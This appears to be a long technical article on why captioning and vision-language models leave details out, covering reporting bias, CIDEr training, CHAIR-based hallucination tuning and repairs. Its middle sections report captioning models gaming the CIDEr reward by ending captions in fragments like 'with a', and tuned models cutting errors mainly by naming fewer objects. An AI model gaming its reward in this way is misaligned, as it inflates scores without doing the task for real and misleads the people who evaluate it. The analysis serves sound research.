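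The fine-tuning test on counting included a control. Ordinary extra data raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's score from 49.8% to only 50.7%, while more counting data raised it to 54.4%, so extra training alone can't explain the gain. But the difference of 3.7 points amounts to about 19 of 507 images. The counting data also came from TallyQA, a set of questions and answers about counting, so the experiment shows that practice at counting helps a model count, but it doesn't show that fuller captions would do the same. Kamath and colleagues say they lacked the resources to collect enough captions to test this.

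*What's "up" with vision-language models?* includes a small experiment that tests the effect of caption wording more directly. "Background" is common in LAION, appearing in 0.84% of captions, so the team tested whether CLIP would understand "a mug with a bowl in the background" better than "a bowl behind a mug". On the same images, two CLIP models averaged 67% accuracy with "background" and 52% with "behind", where guessing gives 50%. The models had evidently learned something about depth, but could use it mainly when the text contained the word that caption writers prefer. The paper warns that "background" is a special case, since the team found no other common word of this kind.

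Other research has found causes inside the models. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the position code, which marks where each patch of an image lies. They mirrored this code from left to right in three open models without changing the pixels. On 84% to 93% of left-right questions, the models then gave the same answer as they did for a flipped image. Some of this effect was due to disruption, because other changes to the code also altered many answers. Still, the models do receive information about direction. In most of the remaining errors, they gave the same relation whichever object the question was about, so they may have trouble working out which object is to the left of the other.

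Even a model that recognizes what an image shows may answer wrongly. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a beach photograph in which women play soccer and men play volleyball. Asked to complete "Some women are playing ___ on the beach", a model may answer "volleyball" because the wording makes that answer likely. When Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, kept a wrong guess of this kind after seeing the image, it could identify the relevant activity 93% of the time if asked directly. This is compatible with reporting bias, since habits of wording come from text that people wrote. But a wrong answer on a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that the model never learned to see the content.

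Results from closed models are the hardest to interpret because their developers have not published the training data. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 90% on both spatial relations and counting. Scale may have improved these skills in them, though it did not in CLIP, or the developers may have collected data for these skills. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, notes that developers increasingly include purpose-built counting data when they train large models. Both models scored far lower on negation, which fits the second possibility somewhat better, because counting and spatial relations are well-known weaknesses that a developer would try to fix. The high scores don't refute the data explanation, but they can't support it unless we know what the models trained on.

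### Results for newer models

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models still make mistakes on the same kinds of content, but the pattern has changed.

Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested counting on photographs with two to ten objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number for 92.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 for 74.4% and Grok 4.5 for 58.9%. With 8 to 80 objects, the figures fell to 51%, 24% and 14%. All nine models in the study counted up to four dots on a white background perfectly or almost perfectly. As Kamath and colleagues observe, small counts are also the ones that people write down, while larger groups become "several" or "a group of". *CountVideoBench* (2026) attributes poor counting to training on image-text pairs, which it says "supply essentially no supervision for cardinality". However, Jia and colleagues cite work in which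 a model's visual features contained the correct count and the error arose only at the output.

Models still have trouble with spatial relations, partly because of the words themselves. In *CueClash* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered 85.7% of 600 questions about relations in three-dimensional space. It scored 96.3% when the objects' positions in the two-dimensional image suggested the right answer, but 75.0% when they were misleading. Its overall score rose to 93.2% when the prompt stated the thresholds that defined each relation, so some of the errors probably came from uncertainty about what the words meant. Left and right also remain difficult. In *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 scored 76% on "left of" and 83% on "right of", compared with 93% on "in front of". In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 71.8% of 500 spatial questions, slightly fewer than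 the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these included questions about rotation and distance, which require much more than understanding a preposition.

*Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models write about negation by having them describe what was missing from scenes with safety hazards, such as an angle grinder without a guard. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash named only 35% to 45% of the missing objects on the reference list. When they did name a missing object, they were right 75% to 92% of the time, so omission was a much bigger problem than error. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, named 45%, about as many as the best of the four.

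Jiang and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 8,770 captions that described only what was missing, which raised its coverage of missing objects from 6% to 51%. This is the clearest sign so far that changing the captions changes what a model leaves out, because the model had to produce the content itself. Part of the gain may come from learning which hazards the dataset tends to list, since the training and test captions came from the same process. The study also had no control model trained on the same number of ordinary captions. All seven open models that the team trained this way reached only about 51% coverage, whatever their size.

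### Rewriting the captions with a model

People won't write full captions unless asked, and asking them millions of times is expensive, so developers have turned to recaptioning, in which a model writes new captions for the training images. An influential early example is DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator from 2023. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues) lists what human captions tend to omit, including the number and position of objects and anything in the background. A generator that learns from such captions has trouble following a detailed prompt.

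The paper's first captioning model learned from the existing captions and inherited "a reluctance to describe details". After further training on a small set of long captions that covered the background, colours, style and any visible text, the model began to write long captions too. This fits the idea that the training target caused the omissions, although the paper shows the change through examples and does not measure how much of each image the captions cover.

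DALL-E 3 was trained on 95% machine-written captions and 5% human-written ones. In smaller trials, generators trained on the long machine-written captions produced images that matched their prompts better. The improvement was slight for human-written prompts and marked for long ones. However, the trials measured this with CLIP scores, which could hardly show whether the new captions had helped with spatial relations or negation, because CLIP performs close to chance on the first and tends to ignore the second.

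Betker and colleagues report that DALL-E 3 was still unreliable with spatial phrases such as "to the left of" and "behind", even though its training images had been recaptioned. They attribute this to the captioning model, which was unreliable about where things were. The captioning model also invented details, such as the species of a plant in a botanical drawing. They describe recaptioning as a kind of averaging, which may be a weakness as well as a strength, because an average caption will lack the details that only a few people would mention.

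LLaVA-1.5's training data shows the same limits. GPT-4 was instructed to include counts and relative positions, and number words were more frequent than in COCO. But when Kamath and colleagues checked those hits by hand, only about half were valid, and many of the rest were mistakes such as a wrong count. Negation and time, which GPT-4 was not instructed to include, were rare. Instructions therefore matter as much for models as for people, but the model must also be able to get the content right. Newer models can supply small counts more reliably than GPT-4 did, but if the results of Jiang and colleagues carry over, they would still list less than half of what is missing from a scene when asked to.

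## Captioning models rewarded for word overlap

From about 2017 until the early 2020s, developers usually trained captioning models in two stages. They first trained the model to imitate human captions, then used reinforcement learning to raise its score on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches several human captions of the same image. Other rewards have since largely replaced CIDEr, but it remains the easiest to analyse because it is one short formula.

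### How CIDEr scores a caption

In *CIDEr*, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) set out to measure how close a caption comes to what most people would write. They knew this differs from quality, since people often prefer a less typical caption. They also asked the writers of their reference captions for descriptions that others were likely to give. A detail that only one person would mention therefore counts for little by design.

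Developers mostly trained on CIDEr-D, a variant that Vedantam and colleagues made harder to game. It works as follows:

1. Split the caption and each reference into sequences of one, two, three and four words.
2. Weight each sequence by its number of occurrences times its rarity, which is the logarithm of the total number of images divided by the number whose references contain the sequence. The word "a" gets a weight near zero.
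3. For each sequence length, compute the cosine similarity between the caption's weights and those of each reference. Shared sequences raise it and unshared ones lower it. Repeating a sequence more often than the reference does earns nothing extra.
4. Multiply each similarity by exp(−d²/72), where d is the difference in length between the caption and the reference, in words.
5. Average over the references and the four sequence lengths, and multiply by ten.

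Papers usually report the average score over all images multiplied by 100.

### Self-critical sequence training

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method that became standard for training on this score. For each image, the model produces one caption by sampling from its word probabilities and another by always choosing the most probable next word. Training makes the words of the sampled caption more probable if its CIDEr-D score is the higher of the two and less probable if it is the lower, by an amount that depends on the difference between the scores.

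The best CIDEr score on COCO's public test server rose from 104.9 to 114.7. The new record came from four models combined, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. A fairer comparison uses one of the team's single models, which scored 99.0 after imitation training and 111.3 after self-critical training.

### Captions that stop in the middle

*Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports that 46.44% of the captions from one self-critical model ended in fragments such as "with a" or "on a". "A tall building with a clock tower with a" scored 160.1, while the model's average was 101.8. Cutting off the fragments lowered the average to 96.1.

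*Meta Learning for Image Captioning* (Li, Chen and Liu, 2019) gives an example of where the extra score comes from. One of the paper's models described a photograph as "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink and a". All five human references mention a shower, but only one mentions a mirror.

The table compares four ways of ending this caption. The calculation follows the CIDEr-D formula except for its simplified weights. A sequence gets a weight of one if it contains a word such as "sink" or "large", and zero if it contains only common words such as "and" and "a".

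| Ending after "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink" | Words in caption | Simplified CIDEr-D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2.07 |
| "and a" | 10 | 2.80 |
| "and a mirror" | 11 | 2.69 |
| "and a shower" | 11 | 3.32 |

Adding the fragment scores higher than stopping for two reasons. The references average about 11 words, so two more words reduce the length penalty, and this reduction accounts for over a third of the gain. The rest comes from new matches, because four references contain "sink and", and two contain "a sink and a" once the commas are removed.

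Naming the shower scores best because every reference mentions it. In Li and colleagues' own scores, the caption with the shower got 2.46 on the sum of CIDEr and SPICE (a score that compares objects and relations), while the caption with the fragment got 1.87.

Naming the mirror scores lower than using the fragment. The word "mirror" matches one reference, but it adds unmatched sequences, such as "a mirror", that lower the caption's similarity to the others. The F1 inclusion rule excludes rarely mentioned details in much the same way. Naming the mirror would still score higher than stopping at "sink", so here the fragment replaces a true detail.

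The model has no access to the references when it writes. If they could mention a shower, a mirror or a bathtub, "and a" is a safe choice because many possible endings start with those words.

Vedantam and colleagues had foreseen that models might game the score. They added the length penalty because the original CIDEr sometimes gave higher scores to long captions that repeated likely words, and they limited the credit for repetition so that models couldn't pad captions to the right length. Neither safeguard prevented the fragments, and the length penalty even encouraged them.

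### Scoring the end of the sentence

A captioning model outputs an end-of-sequence token when it has finished. If the reward counts this token as a word, it penalizes fragments. Human captions almost never end in "a", so "a" followed by the token is a rare sequence, which gives it a high weight, and it matches none of the references, while "toilet" followed by the token matches two of the bathroom references.

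Rennie and colleagues had already reported in an appendix that when they left the marker out, most of the gains in score came from fragments, and that including it completely solved the problem. Many later developers still left it out. Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023), in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, inspected the code of published captioning systems and found that 8 of 25 omitted the marker, but they could not find the code for another five.

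Leaving out the marker raised the score of AoANet, a 2019 system, by 4.1 points on validation images. Hu and colleagues' own model gained an average of 2.0 points on test images, and about half of its captions ended in fragments. They put the gap between the best systems of 2019 and 2020 at only 1.8 points, so researchers who included the marker could appear to be a year behind.

Guo and colleagues tried a different repair. During training, they allowed the model to choose only words that completed a three- or four-word sequence found at least five times in human captions. In a second version, they allowed only words to which a small neural language model assigned a high enough probability. Both versions eliminated the fragments. The table shows how much the repairs lowered CIDEr scores.

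| Repair | Test | With fragments | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the end marker (Hu and colleagues) | Offline | 130.9 | 128.9 |
| Allow only familiar four-word sequences (Guo and colleagues) | Offline | 105.7 | 102.0 |
| The same | COCO server | 109.3 | 104.7 |
| Neural language model (Guo and colleagues) | Offline | 105.7 | 105.9 |
| The same | COCO server | 109.3 | 104.3 |

The neural language model did not lower the score offline but lowered it by five points on the server, where 72.7% of the unrepaired model's captions had ended in fragments. Volunteers who compared captions from the four-word version of the repair with those from the unrepaired model preferred the repaired captions, which had scored lower, in 400 of 1,000 judgements and the unrepaired ones in 251.

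It is harder to tell whether the fragments also made the captions leave out content. After Hu and colleagues cut the fragments off, the remaining text scored 127.3, compared with 128.9 for the model trained with the end marker. The lower score suggests that some content was lost, but cutting also shortens the captions, which CIDEr-D penalises in itself.

CIDEr is still used as a test score. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports it and describes it as intrinsically capturing grammar. But nearly half of one model's captions ended in phrases like "with a", which is good evidence against that description, at least when the score ignores the end marker.

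### Complete sentences that fit many images

Captions that are grammatical and true but too general are harder to spot than fragments. *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* (Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto, 2022) shows four different photographs for which a CIDEr-trained model wrote the same caption. The model left out distinguishing details, such as boats being "tied" or "docked", and never used either word in the evaluation.

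A caption can also lose most of its score by including accurate details. For a photograph in Li and colleagues' paper, "a horse drawn carriage on a street" scored 3.25, while "two horses pulling a carriage in front of a building" scored 1.15. The second caption gives the number of horses and mentions the building, but few of the references do either. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) finds a similar pattern with a different measure of similarity. A caption was closer to the consensus of an image's other captions when it mentioned more things that they also mentioned, and further from it when it mentioned more things that none of them did.

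Much of this blandness probably came from the references that the model had already imitated, and CIDEr training did little to discourage it. Retrieval tests, in which a second model searches for the original image using its caption, help separate the two influences. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the right image came first for 55.6% of captions from the model without reinforcement learning, but for only 38.9% after training on CIDEr and SPICE. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because the first model had been trained to write distinctive captions. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022), the figure fell only slightly, from 21.8% after ordinary imitation to 20.9% after CIDEr training.

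Honda and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the training procedure. Reinforcement learning can reward only words that the model samples, and a model that has imitated human captions mostly samples common ones. Training then makes the common words even more probable, and the rare words disappear. One of their models used only 753 of the almost 9,500 words in its vocabulary on the test images.

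They then retrained only the model's output layer, for a single pass over the human captions. The model now used 1,458 different words, and retrieval rose from 26.6% to 30.6%, while CIDEr fell from 127.7 to 118.7. A stronger version that emphasised rare words used 1,776 words and raised retrieval to 32.5%, but its CIDEr score was 103.1. The rest of the network, which processes the image, had not changed, so it evidently already held some of the information that the earlier captions left out.

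### Rewarding a match with the image

Changing the reward alone also makes captions more specific, so sampling can't be the whole explanation. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* kept the self-critical method but replaced CIDEr with CLIP's score for how well a caption fits the image. This score doesn't use reference captions, so a true detail can raise it even if no annotator mentioned that detail.

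Training on the CLIP score alone introduced a new problem of incoherent captions, such as one for an airport that ended in "terminal window motion position area motionn". The team therefore trained CLIP's text encoder to distinguish human captions from copies with repeated, missing or shuffled words, and added the resulting grammar score to the reward.

To measure detail, the researchers built a test called FineCapEval. For each of 1,000 images, five people wrote a detailed caption and listed phrases for the background, the objects and their attributes, and the relations between objects. The last three columns of the table give the average percentage of words in these phrases that also appear in a model's caption. The CIDEr and retrieval scores come from the ordinary COCO test images.

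| Reward | CIDEr | Retrieval | Background | Objects | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation) | 110.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| CIDEr and CLIP | 124.6 | 24.4 | 13.0 | 23.4 | 21.7 |
| CLIP | 11.2 | 42.5 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 24.9 |
| CLIP and grammar | 71.0 | 35.8 | 21.8 | 25.5 | 27.5 |

CIDEr training improved coverage over imitation in all three categories, so it does not simply strip content from captions. The gain was by far the largest for objects, which COCO's references describe more fully than backgrounds or relations. With the CLIP and grammar reward, coverage of backgrounds rose much further, from 13.1% to 21.8%, even though the CIDEr score fell by over 50 points. Adding CLIP to CIDEr while keeping the references barely improved detail.

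These figures are somewhat biased towards the CLIP rewards, because the retrieval test also used a CLIP model and the word measure doesn't penalise extra or false words. The human comparison is better evidence. Annotators preferred captions from the CLIP and grammar reward in 51.0% of overall judgements and those from CIDEr in 30.8%. The split was 53.9% to 25.4% for backgrounds, but only 49.2% to 39.6% for relations. Compared with plain imitation, the result for relations was almost a tie (44.6% to 44.2%). Weak results on relations are to be expected from a reward based on CLIP, which barely distinguishes "on" from "under".

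### What has replaced these rewards

Current captioning models write paragraphs, so matching their output to short reference captions makes little sense. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) rewards a caption for being useful, measured, as in *CaptionQA*, by how many multiple-choice questions a text-only model answers correctly from it. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote captions about as informative as those of a 72-billion-parameter model. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video and adds a term for length.

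This reward credits a caption for mentioning a missing lid if one of the questions asks about it. However, Xing and colleagues kept only questions that a small vision model could answer with the image and not without it. This filter removes questions whose answers a reader could guess, but it also removes questions about details the small model failed to see, so the captioning model gets no credit for describing those details.

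Developers also still use references, but in different ways. *One Reference or Many?* (2026) merges the five human captions of each image into a single training target that keeps every detail unless the captions contradict each other. The merged caption would include the bathroom's mirror, which four of the five writers left out. *RubiCap* (2026) uses rubrics to guide reinforcement learning for detailed captions. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks a caption claim by claim and uses the reference to decide which content matters most. It also gives limited credit for details that the video supports but the reference lacks.

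## Vision-language models trained to name fewer wrong objects

Training on CIDEr could also make captioning models name more objects that weren't in the photograph. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tested five models with and without it. In three, CIDEr training raised the share of captions with such an error, in one case from 8.4% to 13.6%. Developers have since trained vision-language models directly against this kind of error. They often measure the result with CHAIR, the metric from the same paper, which doesn't penalize leaving out a real object.

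### How CHAIR works

CHAIR looks for the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels, such as cups and sinks, and treats synonyms as the same object. An object counts as real if it appears in COCO's labels or in the human captions of the photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues used both sources because people often leave objects out of captions, while the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables. The metric has two versions:

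- *CHAIRi* is the number of wrong object mentions divided by the number of all object mentions.
- *CHAIRs* is the share of captions that contain at least one wrong object.

Suppose a photograph shows a sink, an oven, a refrigerator, a cup and a bowl. The caption "a kitchen with a sink, an oven, a refrigerator, a cup and a clock" mentions five objects, and the clock is wrong, so CHAIRi is 20% and coverage is 80%. The caption "a kitchen with a sink and an oven" has a CHAIRi of 0% and a coverage of 40%. The second caption gets the better CHAIR score, but a model can write it without better vision by stopping before it reaches the objects it is less sure about. CHAIR also ignores kettles, whether they are real, invented or left out, because they are not among the 80 kinds of object.

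Rohrbach and colleagues acknowledged that missing an important object is also a failure. They focused on wrong objects because captions are summaries and because earlier research had found that people care more about correctness than detail. But visually impaired people differed in whether they preferred correctness or coverage. These are reasonable grounds for using CHAIR as one test among several, but using it as a training target is riskier, because a model penalized only for errors learns to leave out anything it is not confident enough about.

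### Four versions of the same model

Lee compared LLaVA-1.5-7B, the base model, with four public versions that other developers had tuned with preference optimisation. The versions differ mainly in where their preference pairs came from:

- RLAIF-V used feedback from open AI models.
- CHAIR-DPO used a reward based on CHAIR.
- CSR had the model score its own captions, with a correction from CLIP.
- HA-DPO inserted hallucinations into captions and marked those captions as worse.

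All five models described the same 500 COCO photographs in detail. The table's last column shows the average number of different kinds of object named per caption.

| Model | CHAIRi (%) | Coverage (%) | F1 | Words | Kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4 | 80.5 | 76.9 | 89.7 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 76.5 | 77.6 | 2.1 |
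| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 75.7 | 75.1 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 83.5 | 2.8 |

All four versions made fewer errors but also covered fewer of the real objects. None differed clearly from the base model on F1, which here counts each kind of object once per caption, so the higher precision and lower coverage roughly cancelled out. On a second set of 500 photographs, CSR's F1 was 2.0 points below the base model's, which is probably more than chance. F1 weights precision and coverage equally, so someone who needs to trust every word of a caption might still prefer the tuned versions.

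### Why equal length is the wrong comparison

The tuned models kept writing long captions but named fewer objects in them. RLAIF-V wrote slightly more words than the base model but named one fewer kind of object per photograph. For a photograph of a truck, it wrote 82 words without naming any of COCO's 80 kinds of object. Researchers sometimes compare models at equal caption length because longer captions tend to contain more wrong objects, but that comparison would miss most of this drop in the number of objects named.

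Lee shortened the base model's captions to match the average length of each tuned version's captions. This reproduced at most 24% of the improvement in CHAIRi, and none of it for RLAIF-V, whose captions were longer than the base model's.

### Comparing models at equal coverage

Lee proposes matching coverage instead. The comparison works as follows:

1. Lee adds a constant to the score of the end-of-sequence token at every step, which makes the base model stop earlier.
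2. The models always choose the highest-scoring token, so the constant changes nothing before the stopping point. The new caption is simply the old one cut short, and a single run of the base model gives the captions for every positive constant.
3. Each constant gives one level of coverage and one CHAIRi. Together they form a curve that shows how often the base model is wrong at each level of coverage.
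4. Lee compares each tuned version with the point on the curve that has the same coverage. To avoid fitting the constant to particular photographs, Lee chose it on half of them and compared the models on the other half, repeating this with different splits.

RLAIF-V lowered CHAIRi by 11.0 points, from 14.4% to 3.4%. Stopping the base model early enough to match RLAIF-V's coverage lowered its CHAIRi to about 7.7%. Early stopping reproduced 61% of the improvement but not the other 4.3 points. The table gives results for three of the versions. HA-DPO's improvement of 2.3 points was too small to divide reliably in this way.

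| Version | Fall in CHAIRi (points) | Fall that remains at equal coverage | Share reproduced by early stopping | Same share on the second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.0 | 4.3 | 61% | 58% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.5 | 2.4 | 77% | 61% |
| CSR | 8.9 | 1.3 | 86% | 74% |

Early stopping works because the base model's later object mentions are more often wrong. Lee's figures imply that about a quarter of the mentions removed to match RLAIF-V's coverage were wrong, compared with fewer than 8% of those kept.

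The models' captions stayed long after preference optimisation, so the training didn't teach them to stop early. The shares show how much of the improvement a developer could have had without any training. They may understate it, because early stopping isn't the best way to make the base model more cautious. When Lee asked the base model for a brief description, CHAIRi was 11.5% at a coverage of 79.0%, while early stopping gave 13.2% at the same coverage. That difference could be chance, but Lee found a similar and statistically clearer one on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images for which people listed the objects.

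### Making the tuned versions write more

If the tuned versions lost coverage only because they stopped too soon, they should recover it by writing more. Lee made them write longer captions by lowering the score of the end-of-sequence token. RLAIF-V recovered 2% of its lost coverage, CSR 4% and CHAIR-DPO 9%, before too many captions reached the length limit.

Most of the extra text repeated objects that the caption had already named. CHAIR-DPO's captions grew from 78 words to 117 and gained 989 object mentions across the 500 photographs, but only 38 of these named a new kind of object. RLAIF-V added a sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake to a caption that already included the people and the cake. Some repeats may refer to a second object of the same kind, such as another person.

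HA-DPO lost less coverage and could recover it, but 61% of its captions then hit the length limit. At that point, its CHAIRi was still 1.7 points better than the base model's because 83% of its object mentions were repeats. This advantage disappeared when Lee counted each kind of object only once per caption.

The evidence that longer captions don't help is strongest for CHAIR-DPO. RLAIF-V's captions grew by only five words on average, which left little room for new objects. Lee also used a single prompt, which asked for a detailed description. A request to list every object might have recovered more of the missing ones.

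### Adding the missing objects back

Lee repaired the tuned versions' captions using the base model's captions, which named about half of the objects that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR had missed. For each object that only the base model named, the repair looks up the probability that the base model gave the word when writing its caption. If this probability is above a threshold, the repair adds a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image." It requires no training and doesn't check the object against the photograph.

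Lee set the thresholds on the first 500 photographs, aiming to match the base model's coverage, and then tested the repair on the second set with the same thresholds. The table counts each kind of object once per caption, so its error rates are higher than CHAIRi. The base model's coverage was 80.1% and its error rate was 26.9%.

| Version | Coverage (%) | Wrong objects (%) | Objects added | Share of these that were right |
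|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 66.4 → 79.2 | 8.4 → 21.6 | 444 | 45% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6 → 79.5 | 7.6 → 25.0 | 565 | 41% |
| CSR | 64.7 → 79.7 | 12.2 → 25.8 | 527 | 45% |

The repair restored nearly all the coverage, but more than half of the added objects were wrong. In the photograph of the truck, it added the truck but also a car and a fire hydrant that weren't there. The error rates stayed below the base model's only because the tuned versions' captions were so accurate before the repair.

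The thresholds for adding objects correspond to probabilities of only 18% to 28%, although Lee describes the added objects as high-confidence. Reaching the base model's coverage required accepting many objects to which it had assigned low probabilities. Selecting objects by confidence still worked better than adding candidates at random, which gave about the same coverage with error rates 1.6 to 3.8 points higher.

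Recovering half of the lost coverage works better than recovering all of it. With thresholds of 56% to 61%, chosen to recover half, RLAIF-V reached a coverage of 72.3% with an error rate of 12.1%. The base model, stopped early to give the same coverage, had an error rate of 17.5%. CHAIR-DPO had an error rate of 12.0%, against 16.4% for the base model at matched coverage. After the full repair, CHAIR-DPO and CSR were no better than the base model stopped slightly early. A developer who wants full coverage would therefore need to check the candidates against the image.

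### The improvement that remains at equal coverage

Preference optimisation made the models more accurate as well as more cautious. At equal coverage, RLAIF-V's CHAIRi was 4.3 points lower than the base model's on the first set of photographs and 5.0 lower on the second. CHAIR-DPO's was 2.4 and 4.6 points lower, and CSR's was 1.3 and 2.5 points lower. On AMBER, RLAIF-V's coverage had fallen by only 1.8 points, so early stopping reproduced just 20% of the model's improvement.

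Lee also tested whether the versions had become better at using the image. For each object word in the base model's captions, Lee compared the probability each version gave it with the probability the base model gave it. RLAIF-V made wrong objects about 1,000 times less likely, but it also made real ones about 15 times less likely (both geometric averages). Most of this difference between wrong and real objects disappeared when Lee swapped in a different photograph, so RLAIF-V must have been using the image to tell them apart. The other three versions showed a much smaller difference, and it didn't depend on having the right photograph.

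Results on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in an image, are less favourable to RLAIF-V. It answered "yes" less often than the base model and was 3.4 to 5.6 percentage points less accurate. When Lee made the base model answer "yes" as rarely as RLAIF-V, its accuracy came within 0.8 points of RLAIF-V's. On these questions, the tuning seems to have made the model less likely to answer "yes" without improving its ability to recognise objects.

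### Short captions as the preferred examples

Preference pairs can also unintentionally teach a model to be brief. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, studied the attention heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the components that control which parts of the image and text the model uses. They looked for heads whose attention to the image was lower around wrong object words, then switched these heads off one at a time to measure their effect. They kept 32 of the model's 1,024 heads.

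They then trained only these heads on preference pairs. The preferred caption in each pair was a human caption from COCO, and the other was a caption by the model that contained a hallucination. They also added a controller that makes object words less likely whenever the 32 heads' attention to the image is low.

On 400 new photographs, CHAIRs fell from 37.0% to 23.0%, but the average caption shrank from 61.1 words to 29.6 and coverage fell from 78% to 70%. With the controller alone, captions averaged 62.1 words, so the training must have caused the shortening. Sandhu and colleagues attribute the shorter captions to the COCO captions, which are much shorter than the model's own.

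The choice of heads did matter, since training 32 random heads on the same pairs didn't improve CHAIRs on a separate set of 200 photographs. Sandhu and colleagues also argue that shorter captions can't explain the whole result, because when both models were limited to 64 tokens, their method had a CHAIRs of 21.5% and the original model 28.0%. However, this limit shortened the original model's captions only to 49.5 words, and that alone lowered its CHAIRs from 37.0% to 28.0%, almost two-thirds of the full method's improvement. The two models' captions also still differed in length, and the comparison didn't match their coverage.

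### Methods that need no training

Other methods change how the model processes the image or chooses words as it writes, without changing its weights. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six of these methods, including two that team members had developed, on three 7-billion-parameter models. They use the term "risk suppression" for reducing errors by making fewer claims about the image.

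They report results on COCO photographs for 18 combinations of method and model. CHAIRs fell in ten of these, and coverage fell in nine of the ten, by between 0.2 and 11.0 percentage points. The largest drop in coverage came from CEI, one of the team's own methods, which lowered LLaVA-1.5's coverage from 79.6% to 68.6% and its CHAIRs from 46.6% to 31.0%. VCD and M3ID, two methods that boost words linked to the image, raised both coverage and errors in two of the models.

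A method called AFTER avoided this trade-off on AMBER, slightly reducing LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations while raising its coverage from 48.7% to 51.4%. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) reports that its own method kept coverage competitive on AMBER, but that several others reduced it. If hallucination-reduction methods generally improved models' vision, they should also help with other visual tasks, but Fazli and colleagues found gains of more than one point in fine-grained perception in only two of the 18 combinations.

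### Training targets that count coverage

If models leave content out because the training target doesn't reward coverage, giving credit for coverage should prevent this. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* that a model can exploit a reward of 1 − CHAIRi, the share of named objects that are in the image, by naming fewer objects. They instead used the F1 score of the named objects, which also falls when the caption misses objects, and penalised the model for moving too far from its original word probabilities.

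With this reward, the CHAIRi of InstructBLIP, another open vision-language model, fell from 25.8% to 6.8%, while its coverage fell only from 71.3% to 70.2%. Prompts designed to discourage hallucination did worse on both measures, with a CHAIRi of 20.9% and a coverage of 63.1%. This supports the idea that the target matters, but Lee's study used a different base model and training method, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

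The F1 reward is also incomplete, because on COCO it covers only the labelled kinds of object. In one of the paper's examples, the original caption describes a skier passing orange flags, and Nguyen and colleagues don't mark the flags as a hallucination. The trained model's caption leaves them out. COCO has no label for flags, so mentioning them would not have raised the reward.

### Newer and larger models

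The trade-off did not appear in Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest model in these studies. In *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) introduced a training method called INFUSE and tested it on AMBER. They also trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on the same data with DPO, a standard form of preference optimisation, and CHiP, a DPO variant for vision-language models.

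| Model | Wrong objects (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 8.3 | 61.0 |
| with DPO | 6.3 | 57.1 |
| with CHiP | 3.9 | 55.4 |
| with INFUSE | 3.1 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.9 | 62.3 |
| with INFUSE | 2.9 | 67.4 |

INFUSE has two stages. The first trains the model to represent an image similarly when parts of it are hidden, and to represent its own text more like responses that people had corrected. The second trains the model to match images with the right text and to imitate the corrected responses. Coverage had hardly changed after the first stage, at 60.2% for LLaVA-1.6 and 62.7% for Qwen3-VL, and almost all of the gain came with the second. Imitation may explain the gain, since a model that imitates a whole response has to learn to name the real objects in it as well as avoid the wrong ones. But the second stage also changed how the model connects images with text, so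 the cause isn't certain.

A model can mention more of the objects in an image but leave out other details. For a photograph of a toddler, Qwen3-VL originally described a collared shirt with orange, red and white stripes. After INFUSE, it mentioned the stripes but not their colours or the collar. This is only one example, but AMBER's coverage score would not reflect the loss because it counts only objects.

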